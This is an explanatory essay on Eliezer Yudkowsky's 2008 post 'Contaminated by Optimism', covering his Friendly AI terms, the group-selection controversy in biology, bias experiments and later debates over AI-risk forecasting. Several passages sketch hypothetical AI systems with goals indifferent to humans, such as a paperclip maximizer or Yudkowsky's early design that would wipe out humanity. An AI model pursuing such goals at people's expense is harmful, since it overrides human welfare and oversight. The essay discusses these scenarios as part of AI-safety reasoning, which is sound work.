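# Yudkowsky's "Contaminated by Optimism": wishful thinking about how an AI will behave

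## The essay and the Friendly AI arguments around it

"Contaminated by Optimism" is a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 6 August 2008. It describes a kind of wishful thinking in which people who want a powerful AI to treat humans well think of a reason why it would, and then find that reason convincing. Yudkowsky argues that such a prediction goes wrong when people form it out of hope, before they have looked at any evidence.

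Yudkowsky was 28 at the time and largely self-taught. He worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit in California that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Overcoming Bias was a group blog about the systematic mistakes people make and how to correct them. The Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* page lists Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson of George Mason University as the blog's two main contributors, and psychology, economics and probability as its usual topics, with "a bit of Artificial Intelligence now and then". In 2009 Yudkowsky founded the site LessWrong as a spin-off, and his posts moved there with their comments.

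In the comments under the essay, Yudkowsky said he was writing so much because he needed help with his research. He thought a useful helper would probably have to read all this material at 15 and then study alone for seven years, so he had better start writing now.

### The terms

Yudkowsky coined the term "Friendly AI", with a capital F, for a very capable AI whose makers have deliberately given it goals that are good for people. The term does not refer to a pleasant manner. An Unfriendly AI is a very capable AI whose goals are not good for people, even if it bears them no malice. His stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Humans matter to it only to the extent that they affect the number of paperclips.

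Yudkowsky uses "optimization process" to mean anything that steers towards some outcomes over others. Human minds do this, and so does natural selection, which has no mind. He wanted a minimal term because he thought the word "goal" misleads people. They picture an agent that wants things, and then wonder whether it might reconsider its goals or realize what its programmers really meant.

A bit is the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities, so ten bits narrow 1,024 possibilities to one. Yudkowsky uses bits to measure how specific a hoped-for outcome is. If a good outcome takes ten bits to specify, a process with no connection to human wishes has, before any other evidence, about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing it.

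### What Yudkowsky argues, and against whom

Yudkowsky begins with biologists who wrongly expected predators to limit their own breeding for the good of the group, and admits to sillier mistakes of his own. He says that when a question has a great many possible answers, most of the work of answering it is noticing the right one, so someone who picks a candidate out of hope has already made most of the error. The older ideal he calls Traditional Rationality doesn't guard against this, because under it people may take ideas from anywhere as long as they test them afterwards. Yudkowsky responds by listing findings about how badly people test ideas. He then discusses an investor who hopes a financial crisis will spare his holdings, and the claim that a paperclip maximizer would keep humans around because diversity helps creativity. He argues that the more a good outcome requires, the less we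 should expect an indifferent process to produce it, and the more we should distrust a clever argument that it will. He would like to tell people to throw their thoughts away and start again from causes, without aiming for a particular result, but he doubts they would see why.

*Contaminated by Optimism* criticizes anyone who expects "an arbitrary mind" to do nice things, including people who have no AI design and no plan to build one. That is a wider target than Yudkowsky had in the comments on *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, a post he had published two days earlier. There he criticized designers, writing that one could toss out all the vaguely optimistic arguments of "meddling dabblers" about how friendly their AI would be.

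A commenter used the essay's advice to challenge Yudkowsky, asking how the search for Friendly AI could work if knowing what you want ruins your thinking. Yudkowsky answered that the rule against deciding what you want applies when you have no control over the outcome. An engineer who wants a bridge to stand can make it stand, but someone who is only predicting what a paperclip maximizer will do has no such influence, so wanting a particular answer can only get in the way.

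### The two posts it follows

Yudkowsky labelled the essay a follow-up to two earlier posts, and the argument needs both.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which Yudkowsky published on 24 November 2007, is about how much a wish leaves out. He imagines the Outcome Pump, a mindless machine that makes a specified outcome more likely. In his example, your mother is inside a burning building. The machine does not accept instructions in English, so you hold up a photograph of her, have the machine match it to her body, and ask for that body to get as far as possible from the centre of the building. The building explodes and flings her out. You could add that she must be alive, but then you would also need to add that she must be uninjured, and so on for everything else you care about but did not think to mention. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe with a powerful genie unless the genie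 shares your whole standard for judging outcomes.

People have since read more into *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* than Yudkowsky meant. He later added a note at the top denying that he ever thought a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand or predict. He says his point is that those values are complex, so one would have to get an AI to *want* a great many things. "Contaminated by Optimism" relies on the same point, because if "nice" is shorthand for a long list of requirements, only a small fraction of possible outcomes are nice.

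The other post explains why people are confident that something will hit the target anyway. In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes the brain as a device for finding solutions that its owner would like, so efficient that it never formulates most of the bad ones. This works well for making plans but badly for predicting a process that has other preferences or none. He calls the resulting error "anthropomorphic optimism", which means predicting that a non-human process will produce what a human would prefer. The post is mainly about how this error happens and how people then disguise it with arguments. Two days later he added a rule, which is to try not to come up with ideas out of hope in the first place.

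On GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, *Contaminated by Optimism* has 22 points from reader votes, compared with 91 for *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, though the sequel drew more comments, 78 to 60. The 2015 book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which collects Yudkowsky's posts from these years, omits the sequel and places *Anthropomorphic Optimism* directly between the post on wishes and "Lost Purposes". One LessWrong reader counted the sequel among the best things on the site and regretted that it wasn't part of any of Yudkowsky's organized sequences of posts.

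### What he had believed as a teenager

Yudkowsky relies a good deal on his own "even sillier mistakes" as experience of the "instant doom" he warns about, but he does not say in the essay what they were. He told the story some weeks later in a series of autobiographical posts, including "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth" (19 September) and "That Tiny Note of Discord" (23 September) (GreaterWrong, 2008).

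Yudkowsky once believed that any sufficiently intelligent machine would be good. *My Childhood Death Spiral* traces this mistake to his admiration for intelligence. His parents used to tell him that experience mattered more, and he concluded that people who played intelligence down did not understand it. In 1996 he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which smarter-than-human minds build still smarter ones, and knew at once that he would spend his life bringing it about. When someone objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he thought it sounded like his parents again. He had used his intelligence to build his own code of ethics, and nobody could explain a moral dilemma to a chimpanzee, so he was sure that superintelligence would bring "supermorality". His reading had prepared him for this belief. *Raised in Technophilia* describes how, at nine,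 he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, which defends technology against predictions of famine and scarcity. It seemed fairly clear to him then who the Good Guys were.

By 1997 Yudkowsky had an argument for building a superintelligence, of any kind, as fast as possible. If anything is truly right, he reasoned, a superintelligence will work out what it is better than humans can, and will do it. If nothing is right, then nothing the machine does can be wrong, so that case can be ignored. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he traces the flaw to a hidden assumption that what is right is the same as what would compel every possible mind.

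A small doubt undid this. In 2000 it occurred to Yudkowsky that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky did not want to take Atkins's money for something he would regret. So Yudkowsky began designing a backup morality for the case he had ruled out, which forced him to ask for the first time how to write a morality into a machine.

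He kept the theory through 2001 and treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan, conceding a little more probability at a time and repairing his old strategy as he went. It fell apart in 2002, when he was writing a science-fiction story about a device that narrows down the future without thinking. Comparing the device with human intelligence and natural selection led him to the general idea of an optimization process. With that idea, he could see that his 1997 design would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use, and wiped out humanity along the way. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates this realization to late 2002, when he was 23.

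This evidence for the essay is only Yudkowsky's own recollection, and he warns that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years. A commenter remembered most of it happening about a year earlier. The broad pattern does fit the essay, since he liked a conclusion, found an argument for it and then spent years patching the argument. In *My Best and Worst Mistake* he adds that he had refused on principle to define "intelligence", and that this allowed sloppy reasoning. That agrees with his claim in the essay that people fool themselves most easily where they know least.

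His escape fits the essay less well. It advises throwing the hopeful idea away and starting again, which Yudkowsky never did. He kept the idea and worked on one part of it in such detail that he eventually understood the mechanism, and then he could no longer believe the idea. He more or less draws this lesson himself in the autobiographical posts, where he says it mattered only that he looked closely, not why.

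### Before and after August 2008

By the time of the essay, Yudkowsky had been writing about Friendly AI for about seven years. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), from the period when he still half believed the old theory, is a book-length design for a goal system that its programmers could correct, with layers of protection against their mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that a Friendly AI should aim at roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and were more the people they wished to be. Even there, he thought that choosing something nice for the AI to do was only moderately hard, and that the hard part was finding any framework that did not automatically kill everyone.

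Two chapters by Yudkowsky followed in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). "Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks" (Yudkowsky, 2006) surveys experiments on how people misjudge danger. "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" describes ways an AI project could end in disaster, such as a programmer building in a favourite political system in the mistaken belief that it makes people happy. "Contaminated by Optimism" applies the psychology in the first chapter to the AI risks discussed in the second.

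Several related posts came soon after it. "Magical Categories" (24 August 2008) is about the gap between the examples people show an AI and the concept they hope it will learn. In "Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness" (30 August), Yudkowsky objects to giving an AI a simple goal on the grounds that pursuing it would tend to help people, since the most extreme way of achieving the goal may not help them at all. The Fun Theory posts of December 2008 and January 2009 discuss what a future worth living in would contain. "Value is Fragile" (29 January 2009) argues that a future shaped by human values with just one important part left out could be worth almost nothing.

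Most of these writings concern what to build or why some proposal would fail. In the August essay, Yudkowsky asks why the person making the proposal would fail to notice the problem. He addresses both kinds of failure in "Magical Categories", where he argues against a real opponent, Bill Hibbard. In 2001 Hibbard had suggested that machines could learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that builders could then base a more intelligent machine's values on that recognition. Yudkowsky said that such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard found this absurd, arguing that a superintelligence would recognize expressions better than any human and would "certainly not be fooled" by smiley faces.

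In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky first addresses Hibbard's design. Photographs of smiles and frowns are consistent with both a rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles and a rule that does not, so the training examples cannot determine which rule the machine learns. Yudkowsky then says that Hibbard would consider it stupid to count a smiley face as a smile, and so it never occurred to him that a very intelligent machine might do it. Hibbard could accept this diagnosis of anthropomorphic optimism without giving up his proposal, but he would have to answer the argument about training examples.

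## The biologists who expected predators to limit their own breeding

Yudkowsky's main example comes from evolutionary biology. Before 1966, several serious biologists, including Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton, believed that predators limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. *Contaminated by Optimism* opens with a summary of this story, which Yudkowsky had told at length in an earlier post, *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*. He treats it as a clear case of anthropomorphic optimism, because the biologists expected natural selection, a non-human process, to keep foxes and rabbits in balance, as people would prefer.

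### Why the unpleasant answer did not come to mind

In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine belonging to a tribe that will soon run short of food. Someone might propose that every couple stop at one child, but nobody would propose that couples have as many children as they can and then hunt down and eat each other's, especially the girls. The second plan would never occur to anyone, just as nobody would think of meeting the shortage by hopping everywhere on one leg. People save a lot of time by skipping options they would rank low.

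But an option only ranks high or low relative to some set of preferences, and natural selection doesn't follow ours. It favors genes that leave more copies of themselves. A gene for eating other animals' young can spread, since the cannibal gets a meal and its own young face fewer rivals. A gene for having fewer young becomes rarer unless something makes up for the loss. Yudkowsky thinks the two are about equally simple as mutations, so evolution has no tendency to produce the pleasant one first. A biologist who wonders how foxes might avoid famine chooses among answers that a human brain comes up with, and cannibalism probably isn't one of them.

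Hardly anyone would accept this mistake if it were stated openly, as the argument that evolution will produce restrained predators because a sensible designer would build them that way. Yudkowsky complains that people who see the flaw keep the conclusion anyway, and look for a reason why natural selection would produce restrained predators. He says the biologists' reason was group selection.

### What restraint would need

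Group selection is genetic change that happens because some groups survive or multiply more than others. Suppose that foxes live in many groups that rarely mix. When a group breeds without limit, eats all its rabbits and starves, the young of a surviving group that limits its breeding can settle the empty territory. If this happens often enough, restraint could spread through the species.

Yudkowsky accepts that this is mathematically possible and argues that it is very difficult. The rabbits that a restrained fox leaves alone do not go only to other restrained foxes. Greedy foxes eat them too, and greedy foxes have more cubs. The gene for restraint can survive only if the benefits go mainly to animals that also carry it. Yudkowsky gives the condition as

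C / B < F<sub>ST</sub>

where C is what restraint costs the fox in offspring, B is what it gives the foxes around her, and F<sub>ST</sub> is the average relatedness between a fox and a neighbour. Relatedness is 0 for two animals that are no more alike than any random pair in the population, and 1 for genetically identical ones. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, sets out the same inequality in the form that the biologist W. D. Hamilton gave it in 1964, to explain why animals make sacrifices for their relatives.

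Say a fox raises one cub fewer than she could have, and the rabbits this spares let her neighbours raise four more between them. C / B is then 1/4. If the neighbours are her full siblings, with a relatedness of 0.5, their four extra cubs count as 4 × 0.5 = 2 of her own. That is more than the one she gave up, so the gene for restraint spreads. If relatedness is only 0.05, the four cubs count as 0.2 of her own and the gene dies out. For it to spread at that relatedness, her neighbours would have to gain more than 20 cubs for each one she gives up.

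Yudkowsky also cites a computer simulation. In its starting case, altruists lose 3% of their fitness, meaning roughly the number of offspring they can expect to leave. Groups made up only of altruists are twice as fit as groups made up only of selfish animals. Each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace 20% of the animals that die. Small changes to these numbers are enough to wipe the altruists out:

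| Change to the starting case | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Altruists and selfish animals both persist |
| Groups of 50 | Only selfish animals remain |
| Altruists lose 6% | Only selfish animals remain |
| Half the benefit to the group | Selfish animals take over completely or almost completely |

If altruism reduces an animal's reproductive success by more than 10%, group selection works only in groups of about five. A fox that raises four cubs when she could have raised five reduces hers by 20%.

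### What Wade's beetles did

In 1976 the biologist Michael Wade published an experiment in which he selected among many separate populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. Every 37 days he founded the next generation from the populations with the most adults in one treatment, and from those with the fewest in another. He also kept control populations without choosing among them by size, to see what selection between individuals would do on its own.

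The control populations shrank from over 200 adults to about 50. The populations he selected still responded within three or four generations, and at times differed from the controls by more than 200%. So selection between groups can change a species quickly, at least when an experimenter applies it this strongly.

Yudkowsky writes in the essay that selecting for small populations in the experiment did not produce restraint "but, of course, cannibalism, especially of immature females". Wade's paper doesn't support this. Wade found that the populations selected for low numbers had become small in several ways. In some, the beetles ate more of their own species' young than the controls did. In others, they took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs.

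The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk* (January 2024), reported that he could not find Yudkowsky's result in the paper. On average, adults in the low-number populations ate eggs and larvae at a lower rate than adults in the controls. Carlsmith saw nothing about female larvae, and wondered whether Yudkowsky had meant to cite another paper. A commenter pointed out that the populations varied around Wade's averages and that cannibalism had risen in some of them, which supports part of Yudkowsky's account. The commenter also found nothing about female larvae, and reasoned that if some populations had been eating mostly females, Wade's table should have shown differences in sex ratio. Goodnight lists a later experiment by Wade, from 1980, on cannibalism in the same beetle. The detail about females may come from that experiment, though Goodnight's short entry doesn't mention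 sex.

Yudkowsky repeats the claim about females in all three of his posts on the subject. The grisly detail suits his argument very well, which was a reason to check it.

Lower fecundity in Wade's beetles is still poor evidence for the biologists' view that nature favours restraint, because Wade deliberately selected populations for being small. In the wild, nobody does this. A small group has to outlast the unrestrained groups, or send out more colonists than they do, by enough to make up for what each restrained animal loses. Laying fewer eggs isn't necessarily a sacrifice, either. Yudkowsky notes in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* that ordinary individual selection can favour four big eggs over eight small ones if enough of the big ones survive.

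### The case for group selection

Biologists still argue about group selection, including about why it fell out of favour. Yudkowsky says observation settled the matter, because predators don't restrain their breeding and their populations crash all the time, though he has forgotten which species the dispute was about. Other accounts put more weight on theory. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2012), who opposes the idea, says in *The False Allure of Group Selection* that most evolutionary biologists rejected it in the 1960s because a tendency to sacrifice oneself for the group would lose out within the group. It could win only if groups split into new groups faster than their members had babies. Pinker thinks this is possible in theory but unlikely in fact. On the other side, Marín, Clark and colleagues (2026), who include Wade, complain in *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection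 revealed by a bibliometric review* that biologists dismissed group selection on theoretical grounds, without evidence against it.

Hardly anyone now defends the original claim about predators. Goodnight, a former student of Wade's who thinks group selection is powerful, counts Wynne-Edwards's use of it among the "dismal failures". Defenders of group selection have shown that it works much better than the early models implied. Goodnight and Laurie Stevens reviewed the laboratory experiments in 1997 and found a response to group selection in every one, generally larger than expected from standard theory.

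Goodnight gives two reasons for the gap. The early models assumed that animals from all the surviving groups mix before they form new ones, which removes most of the differences between groups, whereas Wade had kept each group's descendants together. The models also assumed that each gene has the same effect whatever the animal's neighbours are like. Goodnight tested the second assumption by selecting communities of two beetle species for traits such as population size. The selected communities diverged. When he separated the species, the differences disappeared, so they must have depended on how the two species affected each other. Selection on individuals of either species can't act on that kind of interaction.

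He also argues that F<sub>ST</sub> in the inequality above is better understood as the share of variation that lies between groups. Living among relatives is only one way to raise that share, so the condition is easier to meet than the fox example suggests. But Goodnight acknowledges that the traits in these experiments, such as the leaf area of a plant, have little to do with altruism. The experiments are good evidence that group selection can work, but much weaker evidence that it has made wild animals self-sacrificing.

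The best-known practical case involves hens. David Sloan Wilson, a biologist who has long defended group selection, describes it in Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*. William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, tried two ways to breed hens that laid more eggs. Breeding from the most productive hen in each cage lowered egg production, because the top hen was often the one that bullied the others out of laying. Breeding from all the hens in the most productive cages raised production by 160% in six generations. Deaths from pecking also fell, from 68% to under 9%, according to Indiana University's *IU biologist’s landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026).

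The hens support Yudkowsky's point better than the beetles do. Muir picked the best layers and got bullies, because a hen could become the best layer in her cage by bullying the others. But the second method, group selection, produced peaceful hens.

Critics object that the hens in a cage were siblings, so Muir had really found selection for helping relatives. Wilson replies that both methods used siblings, so kinship can't explain why the results differed. Still, kinship seems to matter a lot. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, bred quail for weight, using the same formula to rank all the birds. They housed some with relatives and others with unrelated birds. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the birds housed with relatives, and by 0.13 grams in the rest. Part of the gap arises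 because, in cages of relatives, the formula also takes into account how the whole group did. Muir and colleagues conclude that the conditions for this kind of selection may be common in nature, though they acknowledge that most biologists think the conditions for the classical kind are rare.

The 2026 review counts 280 studies of selection at more than one level, 180 of them in laboratories. But Marín and colleagues say a study "supports" their view if it measured selection at several levels, whichever level mattered most, and in a number of the field studies selection on individuals was stronger. They also expect that some studies that found no group effect were never published.

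### Restraint in a virus

The closest match to what Wynne-Edwards had in mind comes from viruses that infect bacteria. Like foxes, these viruses can use up their prey and then die out. In one experiment, biologists spread the bacterium *E. coli* and a virus called T4 across a large network of small populations, and varied how the virus could move between them. Greedy strains displaced restrained ones when the two shared hosts, but restrained strains were more productive on their own. The restrained strains came to dominate when the virus could move only between nearby populations, while the greedy ones did when it could move anywhere. The experimenters set the pattern of movement and let the virus evolve, whereas Wade and Muir selected the groups themselves.

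*The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of research on how much harm parasites evolve to do, explains why distance matters. A greedy parasite that spreads only locally soon infects every host nearby and runs out of new ones, while a restrained one still has healthy hosts around it. *Social Bacteriophages*, a 2020 review, connects this to the general rule that cooperation evolves when cooperators mostly meet other cooperators. The virus met this condition, which is the same one Yudkowsky set for the foxes.

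Yudkowsky could accept all of this. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* he concedes that group selection later revived "in drastically different form". He accepts that some group selection occurs in any population with local neighbourhoods, and that biologists who leave it out will miscalculate. He adds that the situation changes entirely if animals evolve ways of enforcing cooperation, which the early theorists had not proposed. *Contaminated by Optimism* is less careful, and calls it "nearly impossible" for group selection to overcome an advantage to the individual.

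### How much of the lesson survives

The example is less clear-cut than Yudkowsky made it, but it still supports a modest version of his claim. Predators in general do not limit their breeding for the good of the group, and selecting for a population size can produce ugly ways of reaching it. But his contrast between the restraint people hoped for and the horror that evolved is too simple, because some of Wade's populations laid fewer eggs and some viruses do spare their hosts. Someone who simply hoped for restraint in T4 would have been right under one pattern of movement and wrong under the other, and could have told which only by asking how the virus spreads.

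The example is less informative about how the biologists came to their belief. Yudkowsky says that they began with a beautiful picture of nature and then looked for a mechanism, but he admits that he never knew them, and he quotes nothing they wrote. Goodnight describes Wynne-Edwards as trying to explain an *apparent* self-regulation of animal numbers. If Wynne-Edwards started from populations that did look steady, then he had some evidence and was asking what could account for it, which is a kind of reasoning Yudkowsky explicitly allows in the essay. Wynne-Edwards would still have been wrong about the cause, but he need not have got the idea from hope.

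## Why hope is a poor source of hypotheses

Yudkowsky cares where the biologists got their idea because he thinks most of the work of answering a hard question comes before anyone compares theories. Suppose a question has about a million possible answers. Picking out the right one takes about 20 bits of information, since halving a million 20 times leaves about one. If evidence has cut the million down to eight, it has supplied 17 bits. Carefully comparing the last eight, which is the part that looks like science, supplies the other three.

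Suppose someone picks one of a million possible hypotheses because they would like it to be true. They have used no evidence, so its chance of being right is still about one in a million. Raising that to even odds would take about six independent experiments, each with a result ten times more likely if the hypothesis is right than if it is wrong. But people who have thought of a hypothesis tend to ask "Could it be true?", as though somebody had already run most of those experiments.

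The arithmetic doesn't make a hopeful guess any worse than a random one, and an honest tester would soon drop either. So Yudkowsky also needs the premise that people mostly defend an idea once they have it. If they know little about the subject, they know nothing that would rule the idea out, and there are so many possibilities that they will almost certainly find a plausible story in which it is true. That is why he tells the hopeful person that, even before weighing the idea, "you've already committed most of the mistake."

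### Working forwards and working backwards

Yudkowsky's everyday example is an investor during the subprime meltdown, the financial crisis that began with risky American home loans. The investor believes the crisis won't hurt his holdings in "Danish deuterium derivatives", a made-up investment. He might have reached this belief by starting from the crisis and following its effects from one market to the next, without caring where they led, which Yudkowsky calls forward extrapolation. Or he might have started from the hope that his money was safe and looked for reasons why it would be, which is backward rationalization.

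Hope can also bias forward extrapolation. Yudkowsky concedes that if we know which way we want each step to go, we tend to picture it going that way. He claims only that extrapolating forward is better than starting with the hope itself.

The essay briefly describes several ways the investor's hopeful thought can lead him astray. Contamination is the influence an idea has on later judgment merely because someone has considered it. The investor's estimate of how bad the crisis will be might drift downwards without his noticing. Confirmation bias affects what he looks for, so he reads about the firms that still need deuterium and skips the news of cancelled orders. He may also stop looking too early because he has found one good reason to relax. In *Priming and Contamination*, a post from 2007, Yudkowsky connects contamination to confirmation bias by explaining that an idea brings compatible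 thoughts and memories to mind, which then help sustain it.

It helps to distinguish them because they have different remedies. The investor can make himself look for bad news, or keep searching after he finds an answer he likes. He can't easily correct an influence he doesn't know about, so contamination is Yudkowsky's best reason for wanting to keep the idea out altogether.

### What the experiments found

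The essay presents its psychological findings as facts, mostly without saying who found them. Yudkowsky had described several of the experiments in his 2006 chapter on cognitive biases.

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that 2-4-6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers. Someone who guessed "numbers increasing by two" would try 8-10-12, hear that it fitted, and announce the guess with confidence. The rule was any three numbers in ascending order. Only 21% of Wason's subjects found it, and the figure is usually about 20% in later versions of the experiment.

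Wason's rule made this habit look especially bad because it was broader than almost any guess, so sets that fitted the guess fitted the rule too. If the rule had been narrower, say even numbers increasing by two, trying 3-5-7 would have exposed the mistake. Still, the experiment shows how little people do to find out that they are wrong. Relatedly, McKenzie (1997) reports in *Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence* that evidence about a hypothesis affects people's confidence in it more than evidence about its alternative does. In McKenzie's computer simulations, this was enough to produce overconfidence under quite general conditions.

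The evidence for contamination comes largely from a 1974 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, and it stopped at 10 for one group and 65 for another. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and what the subjects thought the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy made no difference. Other experimenters asked what year Einstein first visited the United States, and found that mentioning 1215 shifted the answers about as much as mentioning a plausible year.

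Psychologists call this effect anchoring. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated a set of well-known experiments with several thousand people, and anchoring was among the effects that replicated most clearly. Some priming effects failed to replicate, including one in which seeing an American flag was supposed to make people more conservative. Yudkowsky's essay treats priming and contamination as a single established fact, which now seems to overstate the evidence for priming. A number shifting an estimate is also very different from a hope shifting someone's whole view of AI.

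Yudkowsky's claim that we change our minds less often than we think has weaker support. Dale Griffin and Tversky asked 24 colleagues, each choosing between two job offers, how likely they were to take each one. On average, they gave 66% to the offer they favoured. If that had been accurate, about eight of the 24 would have taken the other job, but only one did.

Yudkowsky takes this to mean that people have usually decided by the time they can guess what they will decide, "in questions of choice, as in questions of fact", but the experiment tested only choice. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, instead attributes such results to underconfidence. He argues that people know a lot about their own preferences, even slight ones, but give too little weight to how much they know when predicting what they will choose. On this account, the colleagues knew which job they preferred and were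 underconfident about choosing it, rather than clinging to a first impression despite contrary evidence.

Yudkowsky says that we demand more proof of unwelcome ideas, asking whether we are *forced* to believe them, whereas we ask only whether we are *allowed* to believe welcome ones. Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested something close to this in 1992. They had people test their own saliva for an invented enzyme deficiency, using a strip of paper that never changed colour. People told that an unchanged strip was bad news waited longer before accepting the result, and were more likely to repeat the test, than people told it was good news.

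Political argument seems to work the same way. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found that students put more time and effort into attacking arguments they disagreed with than ones they agreed with. The effect was stronger in students who knew more about politics, since they had more material for counterarguments. This is in tension with Yudkowsky's claim that people deceive themselves most easily where they know least. Knowledge protects people when it rules an idea out, as physics rules out a perpetual motion machine, but otherwise it may just help them make better excuses.

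None of these experiments shows that wanting something makes people expect it. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed the research on that question in 2007 and found only limited evidence that desire by itself raises expectations. This weakens the essay's argument but doesn't refute it, because the argument depends mostly on people defending the ideas they start with. Wason's subjects did that even for a rule about numbers, which they had no reason to care about.

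### Is the source really at fault?

But if people defend any idea they start with, it is less clear why Yudkowsky singles out hope. One commenter under the essay made this objection, pointing out that Yudkowsky's facts of life all describe mistakes people make *after* becoming attached to a bad hypothesis. On this view, people may take their hypotheses from anywhere, but should worry about getting too attached to one.

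Some evidence suggests that people can correct themselves at that later stage. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people questions with two possible answers. Those who chose an answer and then wrote down a reason against it judged more accurately how likely they were to be right. Writing down a reason in favour didn't help. General warnings have been less effective. Telling people not to let a starting number influence them did little or nothing to reduce anchoring, and Wilson and Brekke's 1994 review of attempts to forewarn people about biases found seemingly contradictory results. In some studies awareness removed the contamination, and in others people corrected for it too little.

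So the commenter is partly right, and a person who has had a hopeful idea can still recover from it. But a question with two possible answers only requires choosing between them, whereas someone wondering what an alien sort of mind will do has to think of the possible answers first. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter quotes the psychologist Norman Maier's rule for that situation, which is that groups should discuss a problem as thoroughly as they can before anyone suggests a solution. The rule applies to gloomy suggestions as well as hopeful ones, and given the evidence, it seems better than a rule against hopeful suggestions alone.

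Yudkowsky's argument needs only two points. An idea that someone picked without evidence starts with no support, and an argument that someone found while looking for ways to support their view is weaker evidence than the same argument found while looking for the truth. If I look through a hundred considerations and tell you about only the three that favour my view, you should discount them even if all three are correct, though you would still have to answer them. Yudkowsky would commit the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of where it came from, if he went further and said that hopeful ideas are false because people hope for them.

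### Yudkowsky's own hopes

Will Pearson, another commenter, applied the argument to Yudkowsky himself. He asked whether Yudkowsky already had an answer he wanted when he worked out how powerful AIs were likely to be, and whether he wanted AI to be powerful so that it could stop death. Yudkowsky answered yes to both questions.

Someone else then asked whether he was allowing for how those hopes affected the hypotheses that occurred to him. A defender replied with one of Yudkowsky's slogans, "reversed stupidity is not intelligence", meaning that wishing for a fast takeoff (a rapid jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it) is no reason to conclude that it won't happen. The critic agreed, but said that a person with that wish should still be less impressed by how many supporting hypotheses they can think of.

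The critic had the stronger argument. The slogan rebuts the claim that Yudkowsky must be wrong, which nobody had made. The critic asked for the same discount that Yudkowsky asks of people who expect AI to be kind, and Yudkowsky gives no reason for exempting himself. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects evidence that he has made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. Its author later said that they would either drop the post's overall claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

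As a different protection, one commenter suggested being truly unsure which outcome would be best. A person who doesn't favour any outcome has no reason to argue towards one. But as the commenter admitted, this isn't always possible, and hardly anyone is neutral about whether humanity survives.

### Whether fear does the same

If an irrelevant number can contaminate an estimate, a frightening picture presumably can too. Yudkowsky thought so in 2006, when he complained that journalists writing about AI cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. "Contaminated by Optimism" warns only about hope, but someone who dreads an AI catastrophe could just as easily start from the catastrophe and look for ways it might happen.

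Yudkowsky answered a suspicion of this kind in November 2021, in a written conversation with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky's institute published it as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). Shah agreed with most of Yudkowsky's individual points but couldn't see how they added up to near-certain death. He said an uncharitable reader might suspect a "Murphy bias", the assumption that the worst will happen unless someone has an ironclad argument for safety, though he didn't believe this himself.

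Yudkowsky replied that forecasts are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. He cited experiments in which people's forecasts for the expected case and the best case were indistinguishable, because they imagined everything going to plan in both. The actual outcome was usually worse than their worst case. When engineers are wrong about a new rocket, it blows up rather than coming back with fewer scratches than they expected. A good forecaster should therefore be pessimistic enough that pleasant surprises come as often as unpleasant ones.

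This is a sensible rule for rockets, where many things have to go right at once. Yudkowsky's own forecasts also have to pass this test, and being gloomier than everyone else isn't enough. Shah offered to bet on whether researchers would grow more pessimistic as they saw their ideas fail, but withdrew the offer because the failure Yudkowsky had in mind would kill everyone. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's who took part, suggested the optimists would answer that plenty of things do work out easily, and that we notice them less because people stop working on them.

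Yudkowsky also compared himself to a time-traveller from a world where the early hopes had failed. TurnTrout, commenting on *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment plans*, the LessWrong copy of the conversation, thought this would sway readers for a bad reason. Yudkowsky has readers imagine a survivor's testimony as an argument that disaster will happen. The objection seems right, and it is close to Yudkowsky's own complaint about the *Terminator* films.

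### What a designer is allowed to want

This argument would also count against hopes of building a Friendly AI if Yudkowsky didn't make an exception for outcomes that people control, such as whether a bridge stands. If a Friendly AI had goals like ours, the cause would be ordinary: people would have succeeded in giving it those goals. A paperclip maximizer has no such connection to what we want.

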